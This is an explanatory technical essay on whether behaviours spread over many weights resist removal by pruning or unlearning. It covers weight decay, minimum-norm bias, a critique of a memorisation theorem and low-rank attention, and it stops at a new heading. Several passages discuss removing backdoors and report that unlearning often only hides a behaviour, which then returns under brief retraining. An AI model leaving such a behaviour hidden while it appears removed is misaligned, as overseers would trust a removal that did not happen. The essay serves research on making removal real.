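# Whether behaviours spread across redundant weights are harder to remove by pruning or unlearning

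## What does it mean for a behaviour to be spread out, and when has it been removed?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into a list of numbers, multiplies these by weights and adds up the products. A neuron computes one such sum and usually applies a simple rule to it, such as replacing negative results with zero. Neurons that receive the same incoming numbers form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on a set of examples. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

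Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate layers of neurons with layers of attention heads. An attention head moves information from one place in a text to another. For example, when a model has to finish a sentence with a name that appeared earlier, a head has to copy the name from the earlier text. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose internals researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A network's components are its neurons, heads and layers, each of which a researcher can switch off as a unit.

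A behaviour is a specific thing that a trained network does on some inputs, such as reciting a memorised passage, recalling a fact or refusing a request. Developers sometimes want to remove a behaviour because the passage is private, the fact is dangerous, or the behaviour is a backdoor, a response that someone implanted in training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. People often argue that this stops any weight from growing large, so many weights must share in producing each behaviour, which makes the behaviour hard to cut out or train away. How much of this is true depends on what "share" and "cut out" mean, and people use both terms in several ways.

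### Ablation, pruning and unlearning

In an ablation experiment, the researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative and observes what the network can no longer do. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to how neurologists learn from brain lesions. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated input. The choice matters because later layers have adapted to the component's usual output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that a sudden zero can do damage unrelated to the component's role. Leaving an ablation in place is also a way to remove a behaviour. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) did this, but cut single connections between components instead of whole components, since a component may also serve other functions.

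Pruning permanently sets weights to zero. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a mask with one entry per weight, where 0 deletes the weight and 1 keeps it. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole components. The simplest rule deletes the smallest weights, which makes the network more compact, ideally without changing its behaviours. Pruning away a particular behaviour requires a different rule that ranks weights by their effect on that behaviour.

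Unlearning changes a trained network so that it acts as if it had never learned certain data (the forget data) but handles everything else (the retain data) as before. This usually involves further training and need not delete anything. One common method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget data. The exact solution, as Jia and colleagues note, is to retrain from scratch without the forget data. That takes too much computation for large networks, so practical methods try to approximate the result.

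### Shared contributions, backup copies and entanglement

Suppose a network recites a certain phone number whenever an internal signal exceeds 0.5, and the signal is the sum of contributions from several weights. If one weight supplies the whole signal of 1.0, deleting it stops the network from reciting the number. If ten weights contribute 0.1 each, deleting one only lowers the signal to 0.9, and it takes five deletions to bring the signal down to 0.5, where it no longer exceeds the threshold. Shared contribution means that many weights each supply part of the signal, as these ten do.

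If ten weights instead contribute 1.0 each, any one of them is enough to produce the behaviour, so all ten have to be removed. Backup copies like these protect the behaviour much more strongly than sharing does, although people call both arrangements "distributed" or "redundant". They also need far more weight in total. The signal here is 10.0, twenty times what the behaviour requires.

Copies that are all active at once may be rare in practice. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that causes inside a network usually add up, each with a measurable effect of its own. He knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model where several causes were active at once and each was sufficient alone. Researchers had instead found standby components, which do little until another component fails. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*,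 studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they knocked out all the heads they had identified as copying "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

Entanglement is a separate problem, in which the same weight serves more than one behaviour. If the single weight of 1.0 also carries the signal for arithmetic, deleting it is as easy as before, but the network loses its ability to do arithmetic too. This difficulty arises even though the behaviour is not spread out and has no backup. Neurons and heads that respond to several unrelated things are common, and researchers call them polysemantic.

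Sharing and entanglement are separate in principle, since ten weights of 0.1 could serve the phone number and nothing else. But they tend to occur together in a network of limited size, because there are too few weights for every widely spread behaviour to have its own. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and 50 behaviours. If each behaviour uses 10 weights, they need only 500 in total, so each can have its own. If each uses 100, that makes 5,000 uses, so the average weight serves five behaviours.

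There is now direct evidence that entanglement itself makes unlearning do more damage to other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models on Wikipedia, varying how strongly each separated biology from everything else, then used the same methods to unlearn biology in all six. At an equal degree of forgetting, the models with the best separation lost about a quarter as much on other topics as the most entangled one under two of the three methods. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and within the noise. Wybitul et al. concede that their training procedure may have altered more than entanglement, and they measured separation in the activity of the final layer, not in the weights. Still, unlike in earlier work, the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

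### Two measures of spread

The most direct measure of a behaviour's spread is the size of the smallest set of components (or weights) whose deletion stops it. This is hard to compute because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the network. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma, 2020) proves that closely related problems in neuroscience, such as finding a circuit's vital neurons, belong to a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Researchers therefore settle for a greedy search, in which they delete the component whose loss weakens the behaviour most, then repeat until the behaviour is gone. If that takes 23 deletions, the smallest set has at most 23 components.

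The participation ratio is cheap by comparison. Write c₁ to cₙ for the sizes of the n contributions, ignoring signs. Then

PR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

It ranges from 1, when one weight makes the entire contribution, to n, when all n contribute equally, so it measures the effective number of weights taking part. Neuroscientists have long used it to estimate how many dimensions a neural population's activity occupies, as the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) explains. It gives 1.0²/1.0² = 1 for the single weight and 1.0²/(10 × 0.01) = 10 for the ten weights of 0.1. The table adds two cases in which the measures differ.

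| Arrangement | Signal | Smallest set | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten weights of 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 (or 6) | 10 |
| Ten copies of 1.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| One weight of 0.55, nine of 0.05 | 1.0 | 1 | about 3.1 |
| One weight of 1.0 and an idle backup | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |

The ratio is the same for ten shares and for ten full copies, because multiplying every contribution by ten doesn't change it. The entropy-based measure that *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) proposes can't distinguish the two cases either, because it also uses proportions. An idle backup contributes nothing while the network is intact, so it doesn't affect the ratio. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) raises this problem for any ranking of components computed on an undamaged network, and found pairs of parts whose effects interact in every circuit it tested. Neither measure detects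 entanglement. If the weight of 1.0 were also used for arithmetic, the first row of the table would be the same.

Despite these limits, the ratio is useful for comparing networks that do the same thing in the same way. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers on a 31-hour clock, once in the ordinary way and once with a change that gave every neuron in a layer an equally strong learning signal. Both versions learned the same trigonometric method. Judged by the size of the neurons' outgoing weights, about 154 of the layer's 256 neurons effectively took part in the ordinary network, compared with 254 in the altered one. Accuracy fell below one half after greedy deletion of 23 neurons in the ordinary network and 61 in the altered one.

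So spreading did protect the computation, though not in proportion to the ratio, and the count depends on how a neuron's contribution is measured. When Sager and colleagues used the effect of removing each neuron instead of its outgoing weights, the effective numbers were closer to 108 and 205. Their networks had only one task, so the experiment isolates spread from entanglement. This makes the theory simpler, but no language model has only one task.

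### Three tests of a removal

A removal is successful only if the behaviour stops, the network keeps its other abilities, and the behaviour does not return quickly after a little more training. Each of these conditions needs its own measurement.

The right target score for a removed behaviour is often above zero. A network that never saw a given photograph of a cat may still recognise the cat, so Jia and colleagues measure success by how close the unlearned network is to one retrained from scratch without the data. Pushing the score below the retrained network's is no improvement.

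How well a model's other abilities survive a removal depends heavily on which ones are tested. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard benchmarks made unlearning methods look better than they were, because the forget and retain data were very different from each other. Removal mostly damages related abilities. Medicine and chemistry suffered more than history did when Wybitul and colleagues removed biology.

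The relearning test measures how fast the behaviour comes back under brief further training, compared with a network that never had it. Without that comparison the result means little, because a network can learn almost anything it is trained on. The choice of retraining data matters for the same reason. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used a sensible design, retraining on two of five forgotten topics and testing on the other three. Correct answers on those three suggest that the knowledge was still in the weights, since the retraining did not supply it.

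A method can stop a behaviour and still fail every other test. Deleting the weight that serves both the phone number and arithmetic stops the recital but also damages arithmetic, so it fails on survival. Keeping the weight of 1.0 and adding a new one of −0.6 fails on relearning. The signal drops to 0.4 and the network stops reciting the number, but the number is stored as well as before, and further training can bring it back by weakening the new weight by a little over 0.1. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearned language models contain neurons of this kind, which suppress the display of knowledge without removing it, and calls them "spurious unlearning neurons".

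Deletion can fail in a similar way when the behaviour was shared. Removing five of the ten weights of 0.1 leaves the signal exactly at the threshold, which stops the behaviour, but raising each of the other five from 0.1 to 0.101 revives it. If a single weight of 1.0 is deleted, the signal is zero and training has to raise it above 0.5. Keeping a shared behaviour from returning therefore requires deleting more than the smallest set of weights that stops it.

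Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, observed this in two-layer networks trained to recognise several patterns of inputs and small enough that what each neuron detects can be read from the weights. They tuned gradient ascent until a network no longer recognised one chosen pattern but still recognised the rest, so unlearning had worked by the standards of stopping and survival. However, the weights had hardly moved. When retrained on the missing pattern, these networks typically recovered it in 7 passes through the data. A student network, trained to imitate the original only on the other patterns and so never exposed to the missing one, needed 17. Even retraining on the other patterns alone brought the missing one back in 46% of the gradient-ascent runs, but never in the student. The unlearned networks' weights were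 moving back along almost exactly the path by which unlearning had shifted them.

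## Why would the smallest-weight solution spread a behaviour out?

In the phone-number example, one weight of 1.0 and ten weights of 0.1 produce the same signal. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is 1.0 for the single weight and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the ten. The usual argument that training spreads behaviours out starts from this difference.

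### Interchangeable inputs get equal weights

Suppose that n neurons all output 1 when the text calls for the phone number. A later neuron takes the weighted sum of their outputs, which has to be 1. Since the n neurons are interchangeable, any weights that sum to 1 will do. Write each weight as 1/n plus a deviation dᵢ. The deviations must sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel and

w₁² + … + wₙ² = 1/n + (d₁² + … + dₙ²)

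The sum is smallest when every deviation is zero, and then it equals 1/n. Putting everything on one weight gives a sum of 1, so sharing equally among n neurons divides the penalty by n. This happens because the penalty squares each weight, so raising a weight from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01, but raising one from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.19.

When the contributions are positive and sum to 1, the participation ratio is 1 divided by their sum of squares, so here the smallest-weight solution also has the highest participation ratio. But it contains no backup copies. Ten weights of 1.0 would have a sum of squares of 10, a hundred times that of the ten shares, so a penalty on squared weights favours sharing but discourages backups.

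Penalties other than the sum of squares also produce the equal split. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that identical inputs get identical weights under any strictly convex penalty, roughly one that rises ever more steeply as weights grow. If two identical inputs had different weights, replacing both weights with their average would leave the output unchanged and lower the penalty. Inputs that are merely similar get similar weights. For a penalty that mixes squares and absolute values, Zou and Hastie showed that two weights of the same sign can differ by at most an amount proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs.

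The *Weight Decay* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which a model's weights on two side-by-side thermometers must sum to 2. Weights of 501 and −499 might fit a small sample slightly better than 1 and 1 because of chance differences between the two readings. But their squares sum to 500,002 instead of 2, so even very weak decay rules them out.

A penalty on absolute values does not favour spreading weight out. The penalty is 1.0 for a single weight of 1.0, for ten weights of 0.1, and for any other split of 1.0 without negative weights. Zou and Hastie observed that when several inputs are highly correlated, this penalty, known as the lasso, tends to keep just one of them, without favouring any particular one.

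### A strong input supplies most of the signal

Some neurons usually respond more strongly than others. Let aᵢ be the output of neuron i when the text calls for the number, so that the signal is a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ, which must still equal 1. Increasing wᵢ by a tiny amount ε adds aᵢε to the signal and about 2wᵢε to the sum of squares, so extra signal from neuron i costs 2wᵢ/aᵢ per unit. If two neurons had different costs, moving some of the signal to the cheaper one would lower the total. At the minimum all the costs are therefore equal, which makes each weight proportional to its neuron's strength:

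wᵢ = aᵢ / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

A neuron's contribution is its strength times its weight, and its weight is proportional to its strength, so its contribution is proportional to the square of its strength. Suppose one neuron has strength 4 and nine have strength 1. The squares sum to 25, so the strong neuron's weight is 4/25, or 0.16, and each of the others has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04. All ten neurons take part, but the strong one contributes 0.64 and the others contribute 0.04 each. Deleting the strong neuron leaves a signal of 0.36, which is too weak for the network to recite the number. The participation ratio of the contributions is about 2.4, whereas it would be 10 if all ten neurons contributed equally.

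So the smallest-weight solution spreads a behaviour widely only if the network has many inputs of similar strength that carry the same information. If only one neuron detects a backdoor's trigger, there are no other inputs to spread the behaviour across.

Under the absolute-value penalty, the smallest-weight solution gives the strongest neuron a weight of 0.25 and every other neuron zero. Each extra unit of signal from neuron i adds 1/aᵢ to the penalty, however large that neuron's weight already is, so drawing the signal from the strongest neuron always adds the least.

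### Gradient descent can reach the same solution without a penalty

In a network that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, gradient descent on the squared error of a training example changes each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's input. Each update therefore adds a multiple of the example's list of inputs to the list of weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of these input lists, so they stay in the span of the data.

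With ten inputs of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the first update raises every weight to 0.05. The signal is now 0.5, so the error has halved, and the next update adds 0.025 to each weight. The weights approach 0.1, the equal split, even though nothing penalises large weights. When the inputs have unequal strengths, each weight's updates, and therefore its final value, are proportional to its input's strength.

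The same argument works with any number of examples. Suppose one set of weights in the span of the training inputs fits all the data, and so does some other set of weights. The difference between them doesn't change any training output, so it is at right angles to every training input, and therefore to the solution in the span. By Pythagoras's theorem, the other solution's sum of squares is larger by the sum of squares of the difference. The only solution that gradient descent can reach from zero is therefore the smallest one.

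Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure rather than a term in the loss. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that the linear result extends to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. Each update is still a combination of training inputs.

Implicit bias and weight decay give the same solution here only because the weights started at zero. Suppose the first two of the ten weights start at 0.5 and −0.5 and the rest at 0. These cancel, so the signal starts at 0 and gradient descent adds 0.1 to every weight, as before. Training ends with weights of 0.6, −0.4 and eight of 0.1, whose sum of squares is 0.60 instead of 0.10. The initial difference remains because fitting the data doesn't require removing it.

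Weight decay does remove the initial difference between the weights. As Dive into Deep Learning explains, decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.995, and after 1,000 steps less than 1% of the difference remains. Decay also makes the signal settle slightly too low, at about 0.99. Comparing networks trained with and without weight decay doesn't measure the full effect of a preference for small weights, because training without decay also favours them to some extent.

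Something similar to the equal split also occurs in problems with much more symmetry. Murray, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Invariance*, studied Hopfield networks, which store patterns as states that the network settles into. Their patterns were graphs, with one neuron for each possible link between two points. Renaming a graph's points doesn't change its structure, and weights that are fully symmetric under renaming have only three degrees of freedom. Murray and colleagues proved that gradient descent without a penalty moves the weights towards the direction of the smallest-weight solution, and that this solution is close to fully symmetric after training on a small random sample of the renamed graphs. Weights with interchangeable roles therefore end up nearly equal even if the network never trains on most of the patterns that make them interchangeable.

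### A theorem about memorised text

None of this explains why removing one behaviour should damage others, which happens when they are entangled. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that the minimum-norm bias also causes entanglement. They found that memorised stories were harder to prune from a language model than memorised random strings, and offered a theorem to explain why.

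The theorem concerns a network of two linear layers, which multiply the input by one table of weights (a matrix) and then by another, so together they act as a single matrix W. Each text enters as a list of numbers with a semantic part, which holds the features that support general ability, and a memorisation part, which can identify the individual text. Many texts occur once in training, and one text is repeated. W* is the smallest matrix that fits the texts seen once, and Ghosal and colleagues assume that it uses only semantic features. To memorise the repeated text, the network must change its output on that text by an amount Δ, whose length is D.

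Here, the size of a matrix means its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Any matrix can be split into separate channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. The squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared singular values. Suppose W* has k channels.

The proof compares two ways to memorise the text:

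- The separable solution adds one channel that responds only to the repeated text's memorisation part. That part has length 1, so the channel needs strength D, which adds D² to the squared norm. Deleting the channel later would not affect any other training text.
- The entangled solution reuses the semantic channels. It strengthens each of the k channels by at most D/(k + 1) and adds one new channel of at most that strength.

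When the squares are expanded, the k + 1 increases contribute at most (k + 1) × (D/(k + 1))² = D²/(k + 1), and the cross terms contribute at most 2D/(k + 1) times the sum of the original strengths. Ghosal and colleagues assume that each original strength is below 1/(2k), so their sum is below 1/2 and the cross terms add less than D/(k + 1). In total, the entangled solution adds less than (D + D²)/(k + 1). With k = 10 and D = 2, this bound is about 0.55, compared with 4 for the separable solution.

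The same reasoning explains the equal split, since many small increases add less to the weight norm than one large increase. Ghosal and colleagues then use the fact that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) ends at the smallest-weight solution from a suitable start. The separable solution isn't the smallest-weight one, so training cannot end there.

### Does the proof work?

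The final inequality, (D + D²)/(k + 1) ≤ D², holds whenever D is at least 1/k, and the paper assumes that D exceeds 1. The paper contains two slips that do not affect the argument. The formal definition of the separable solution puts the extra channel in the semantic subspace, which is evidently a misprint because the surrounding text puts it in the memorisation subspace. The paper also uses k for both the number of repetitions and the number of channels.

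The result about gradient flow comes from Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*. In a two-layer network, each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights, so starting near zero no longer guarantees by itself that the product of the layers stays in the span of the data. They proved that the product ends at the smallest solution if the second layer starts at zero and the rows of the first start at right angles to one another and equal in length. Real networks start from random weights, but this difference is modest. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) showed that wide linear networks with suitably scaled random weights probably end near the smallest solution too.

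Ghosal and colleagues never show that an entangled solution exists, which is the serious problem with their argument. They assume that the network can memorise the text in both ways, then compare the norms. But a matrix with small enough strengths is an alternative to the separable solution only if it still gives the right output on every training text.

The smallest matrix that does so can be worked out exactly. Let r be the part of the repeated text's input that no weighted sum of the other inputs can reproduce. Then the solution is

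W* + Δrᵀ/|r|²

where |r| is the length of r, and the product Δrᵀ is a matrix with a single channel. The squared norm exceeds that of W* by D²/|r|². Because r is at right angles to all the other inputs, the added term leaves their outputs alone.

Under the theorem's assumptions, r contains the whole memorisation part. If a weighted sum of the other inputs can reproduce the semantic part, then r contains nothing else. The formula then gives exactly the separable solution, so gradient flow ends at the solution that the theorem rules out.

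This is consistent with the theorem only because no entangled solution of the required kind exists in that case. The channels of W* respond to directions that the other texts use, so altering them would spoil those texts' outputs. Only the new channel can carry the memorised change. Its strength is at most D/(k + 1), so r has to be at least k + 1 long to compensate. With k = 10, the repeated text would need a semantic component almost eleven times as long as its memorisation part, and no combination of the other texts could reproduce that component. This describes an ordinary story poorly, because other stories share most of its features. The theorem is meant to apply to "natural" sequences, but the paper does not define "natural" mathematically.

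A small example with two semantic features and one memorisation feature shows what the smallest solution does instead. The text seen once has input (1, 0, 0) and target output 0.2, so W* is (0.2, 0, 0). The output for the repeated text must be 1.2, which is 1.0 more than W* would give.

| Repeated text's input | Smallest-weight solution | Memorisation feature's share of the extra 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
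| (1, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0, 1.0) | 1.0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, 2, 1) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 |

In the first row, the repeated text has no unusual semantic feature, and the memorised signal is completely separate. In the last row, the unusual feature and the memorisation weight share the signal 4 to 1, the ratio of the squares of the features' strengths, as with the ten neurons. Deleting the memorisation weight then removes only a fifth of the signal. The minimum-norm bias spreads the memorised signal into the feature that the other text doesn't use, but the weight on the first feature, which the other text does use, is 0.2 in every row.

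A single weight can still affect the outputs on more than one text, depending on how the inputs represent the texts. Suppose the text seen once is (1, 1), with output 0.2, and the repeated text is (1, −1), with output 1. The only weights that fit are 0.6 and −0.4. Deleting either one changes the output on the first text, to −0.4 or 0.6, so pruning fails. Subtracting 0.5 from the first weight and adding 0.5 to the second removes the memorised output completely and keeps the 0.2. The memorised output is therefore hard to remove by pruning but easy to remove by unlearning. A preference for small weights doesn't cause this, because only one pair of weights fits the data.

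*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows that such exact removal is possible for linear models in general. It defines the ideal unlearned model as the smallest-weight fit to the retained data, which is W* in this setting, and proves that a search restricted to changes that don't affect the retained outputs can recover it from the trained weights. However, the search needs information about the retained data, and Ghosal and colleagues point out that whoever updates a model later often lacks access to its training data. The theorem neither supports nor explains Ghosal and colleagues' experimental finding that ordinary stories are harder to remove.

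### Where the linear argument stops

Language models are not linear, and most theory beyond the linear case concerns small networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative results with zero. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes the implicit bias of two-layer ReLU networks as largely an open question when the task is to predict numbers. It proves that if the weights start very small, gradient flow ends within a constant factor of the smallest possible weights, but only when the training inputs are all at right angles to one another. Interchangeable inputs like the ten neurons could still share a behaviour under such a result, but a constant factor allows the shares to be quite uneven.

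Even without ReLUs, the bias depends on how the layers are connected. In a diagonal linear network, each input is multiplied by its own chain of weights, and the results are combined only at the end. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, when the weights start very close to zero, gradient flow minimises a modified sum of absolute values instead of a sum of squares, which favours relying strongly on a few inputs over relying equally on many.

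## When does weight decay concentrate a behaviour instead?

The equal split in the last section relied on the signal passing through a single layer of trained weights. In a deep network, several layers multiply the signal in turn, and weight decay penalises the weights in all of them. This changes which arrangement of weights produces the behaviour with the smallest penalty.

### Chains of weights

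Suppose the phone-number signal can travel along n chains of L positive weights each, and no two chains share a weight. A chain's strength is the product of its weights, and the n strengths must sum to 1.

Consider one chain of strength p. If two of its weights, a and b, differ, replacing both with √(ab) keeps the product the same and lowers the sum of squares by a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)². At the minimum all L weights are therefore equal to p^(1/L), and the chain costs L × p^(2/L). If the n chains have equal strengths of 1/n, the total is

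n × L × (1/n)^(2/L) = L × n^(1 − 2/L)

| Weights per chain (L) | One chain | Eight equal chains | The penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | spreading |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | concentration |
| 4 | 4 | about 11.3 | concentration |

Halving a chain's strength reduces its weight decay penalty by less when the chain has more weights. With one weight per chain, a half-strength chain has a quarter of the full chain's penalty, so splitting a behaviour across two of them lowers the total. With two weights, it has half the penalty, so splitting makes no difference. With three, it has 63% of the penalty, so splitting raises the total. Full backup copies always increase the penalty, because n chains of strength 1 have n times the penalty of one, whatever their depth.

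The tie at L = 2 holds only if all the chains have equally strong inputs. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a network of separate two-weight chains with weight decay is equivalent to the lasso, which penalises absolute values, so the strongest input supplies the whole signal. In the earlier example with one neuron of strength 4 and nine of strength 1, deleting the strong neuron left a signal of 0.36, but with two weights per chain it would leave none.

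Without weight decay, whether a behaviour spreads also depends on the size of the starting weights. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gradient flow in such networks shifts from minimising absolute values to minimising squares as the starting weights get larger. Large starting weights can therefore restore the preference for spreading.

### The penalty on a ReLU neuron

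Neurons in ordinary networks don't form separate chains, since each has many incoming and outgoing weights. But doubling all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving all its outgoing weights cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, though the sum of its squared weights may go up or down.

Let w be the list of a neuron's incoming weights and v the list of its outgoing weights, with lengths |w| and |v|. Multiplying w by γ and dividing v by γ gives a sum of squares of γ²|w|² + |v|²/γ², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. For example, lengths of 4 and 1 give 16 + 1 = 17, but rescaling both to 2 gives 4 + 4 = 8. At the minimum, every ReLU neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of equal length, a result that Parhi and Nowak (2023) call the neural balance theorem in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*. Each neuron's share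 of the penalty is then 2|w||v|.

Because this product isn't squared, the penalty on a two-layer network becomes proportional to the sum of the lengths |v| if each neuron's incoming weights are rescaled to length 1. This penalty, which statisticians call the group lasso, treats all of a neuron's outgoing weights as one group and tends to set whole groups to zero, which switches those neurons off. As Parhi and Nowak explain, weight decay can therefore favour solutions with few active neurons, even though the same penalty on a linear model doesn't set any weights to zero.

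Weight decay's effect on a behaviour depends on which part of the network one examines. Suppose ten interchangeable inputs, each equal to 1, feed a layer of ReLU neurons whose outputs sum to the phone-number signal.

- If each input has its own ReLU neuron, the network consists of ten two-weight chains, and the sum of squares is at least 2.
- If one ReLU neuron reads all ten inputs equally, the sum of squares can be as low as 2/√10, or about 0.63. Each incoming weight is then about 0.18 and the outgoing weight about 0.56.

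The solution with the lower weight decay penalty spreads the behaviour evenly over the inputs but can send it all through one neuron. With ten inputs, deleting one removes only 10% of the signal, while deleting that neuron removes all of it.

However, ten identical neurons that each read all ten inputs and supply a tenth of the signal also have a smallest possible sum of squares of about 0.63. Merging exact duplicates therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, but merging neurons that read different inputs does, provided that the merged neuron gives the same outputs on the training data. For example, if inputs are never negative, one neuron that reads x₁ + x₂ can replace a neuron that reads x₁ and another that reads x₂. If both outgoing weights are 1, this lowers the smallest possible sum of squares from 4 to about 2.83.

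Two results limit how much sparsity to expect. Parhi and Nowak describe a theorem that, for two-layer ReLU networks with a single number as input, some optimal solution always uses fewer neurons than there are training examples. This is a strong restriction with 20 examples but hardly any with billions. Training also may not find the solution with the smallest penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say in *PathProx* that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that theory predicts. Their own training algorithm, which shrinks the product |w||v| directly and can set it to exactly zero, found sparser networks with the same objective.

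### Two matrices multiplied together

The same reasoning applies to whole matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of its channels whose strength, or singular value, isn't zero. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. For a channel of strength s in the product, the sum of squares is smallest when each matrix contributes √s, which gives a total of 2s. The smallest sum of squares that can build the whole product is therefore twice the sum of its singular values, which is called the nuclear norm. Penalising the nuclear norm affects channels as the lasso affects single weights, so it tends to remove weak channels altogether and lower the product's rank.

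Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that the correspondence also holds at local minima. Every local minimum of a loss with decay on the two matrices is also a local minimum of the same loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, when the product's rank is limited to what the two matrices allow. Under gradient flow, the difference between the two penalties shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. The pressure towards low rank therefore begins well before training has finished.

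They also solved a simple case, a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the data call for a channel of strength s and decay has strength λ, the trained network gives that channel strength s − λ, or zero if s is below λ. A single matrix would instead give every channel strength s/(1 + λ). Suppose that λ is 0.3 and the data call for five channels:

| Strength in the data | Two matrices | One matrix |
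|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.77 |

The single matrix keeps all five channels, but the pair loses the weakest one.

Transformers contain such pairs in every attention head. The product of the query and key matrices determines which places in the text the head reads from, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what it passes on. Kobayashi and colleagues measured rank as the fraction of a product's singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. They trained language models with 125 million weights and changed only the decay on the attention matrices. More decay gave lower rank in both products, and even the common setting of 0.1 reduced it noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer trained on photographs showed the same pattern.

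The lower rank did little harm to the language models' predictions. Raising attention decay from 0 to 0.1 improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.05 to 0.11 on scores of about 12. Raising it to 0.25 made the score slightly worse again. In Meta's pretrained Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights, Kobayashi and colleagues found that half the sum of squares almost exactly matched the nuclear norm in every head. Decay was therefore acting as a nuclear-norm penalty there, but we can't tell from this match how many channels the model lost as a result.

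Weight decay may reduce rank only slightly at ordinary settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measured the same products in models with about a billion weights. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the query-key product, but the default setting left the attention matrices close to full rank. The value-projection product stayed close to full rank even at a decay of 1.0, ten times the common setting. Kobayashi and colleagues' theorem correctly predicts that weight decay pushes toward lower rank, but the size of the effect in a large model has to be measured.

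Most of a transformer's neurons lie between two matrices with a non-linear step in the middle, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori studied deeper networks, including some with non-linear steps, in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025). They proved that if gradient descent with weight decay settles in a deep linear network with one output, every matrix before the last layer has at most one channel. For non-linear networks they used the stable rank, which they define as the Frobenius norm divided by the largest singular value. It is 1 for a matrix with a single channel and 10 for a matrix with 100 equally strong channels.

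The paper's guarantee for non-linear networks is weak at ordinary strengths of decay. It sets a minimum for the average of 1 divided by the stable rank, so a higher minimum means fewer effective channels. For three layers and a decay of 0.0001, as in some of the paper's experiments, the version that depends only on decay and depth gives a minimum of about 0.003, but 1 divided by the stable rank is already at least 0.1 for any 100-by-100 matrix.

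The evidence for low rank in deeper non-linear networks therefore comes from measurement. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, at several strengths of decay. The average of 1 divided by the stable rank rose with decay, even when the networks misclassified many training inputs. They also found stable ranks far below the matrices' widths in six published language models, including GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. This finding is weaker than it looks because the stable rank can't exceed the square root of the width, so even a matrix 2,500 wide with equally strong channels would score only 50. They also had no versions of these models trained with different decay, so they couldn't tell how much decay contributed to the low stable ranks.

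### A single direction can involve every neuron

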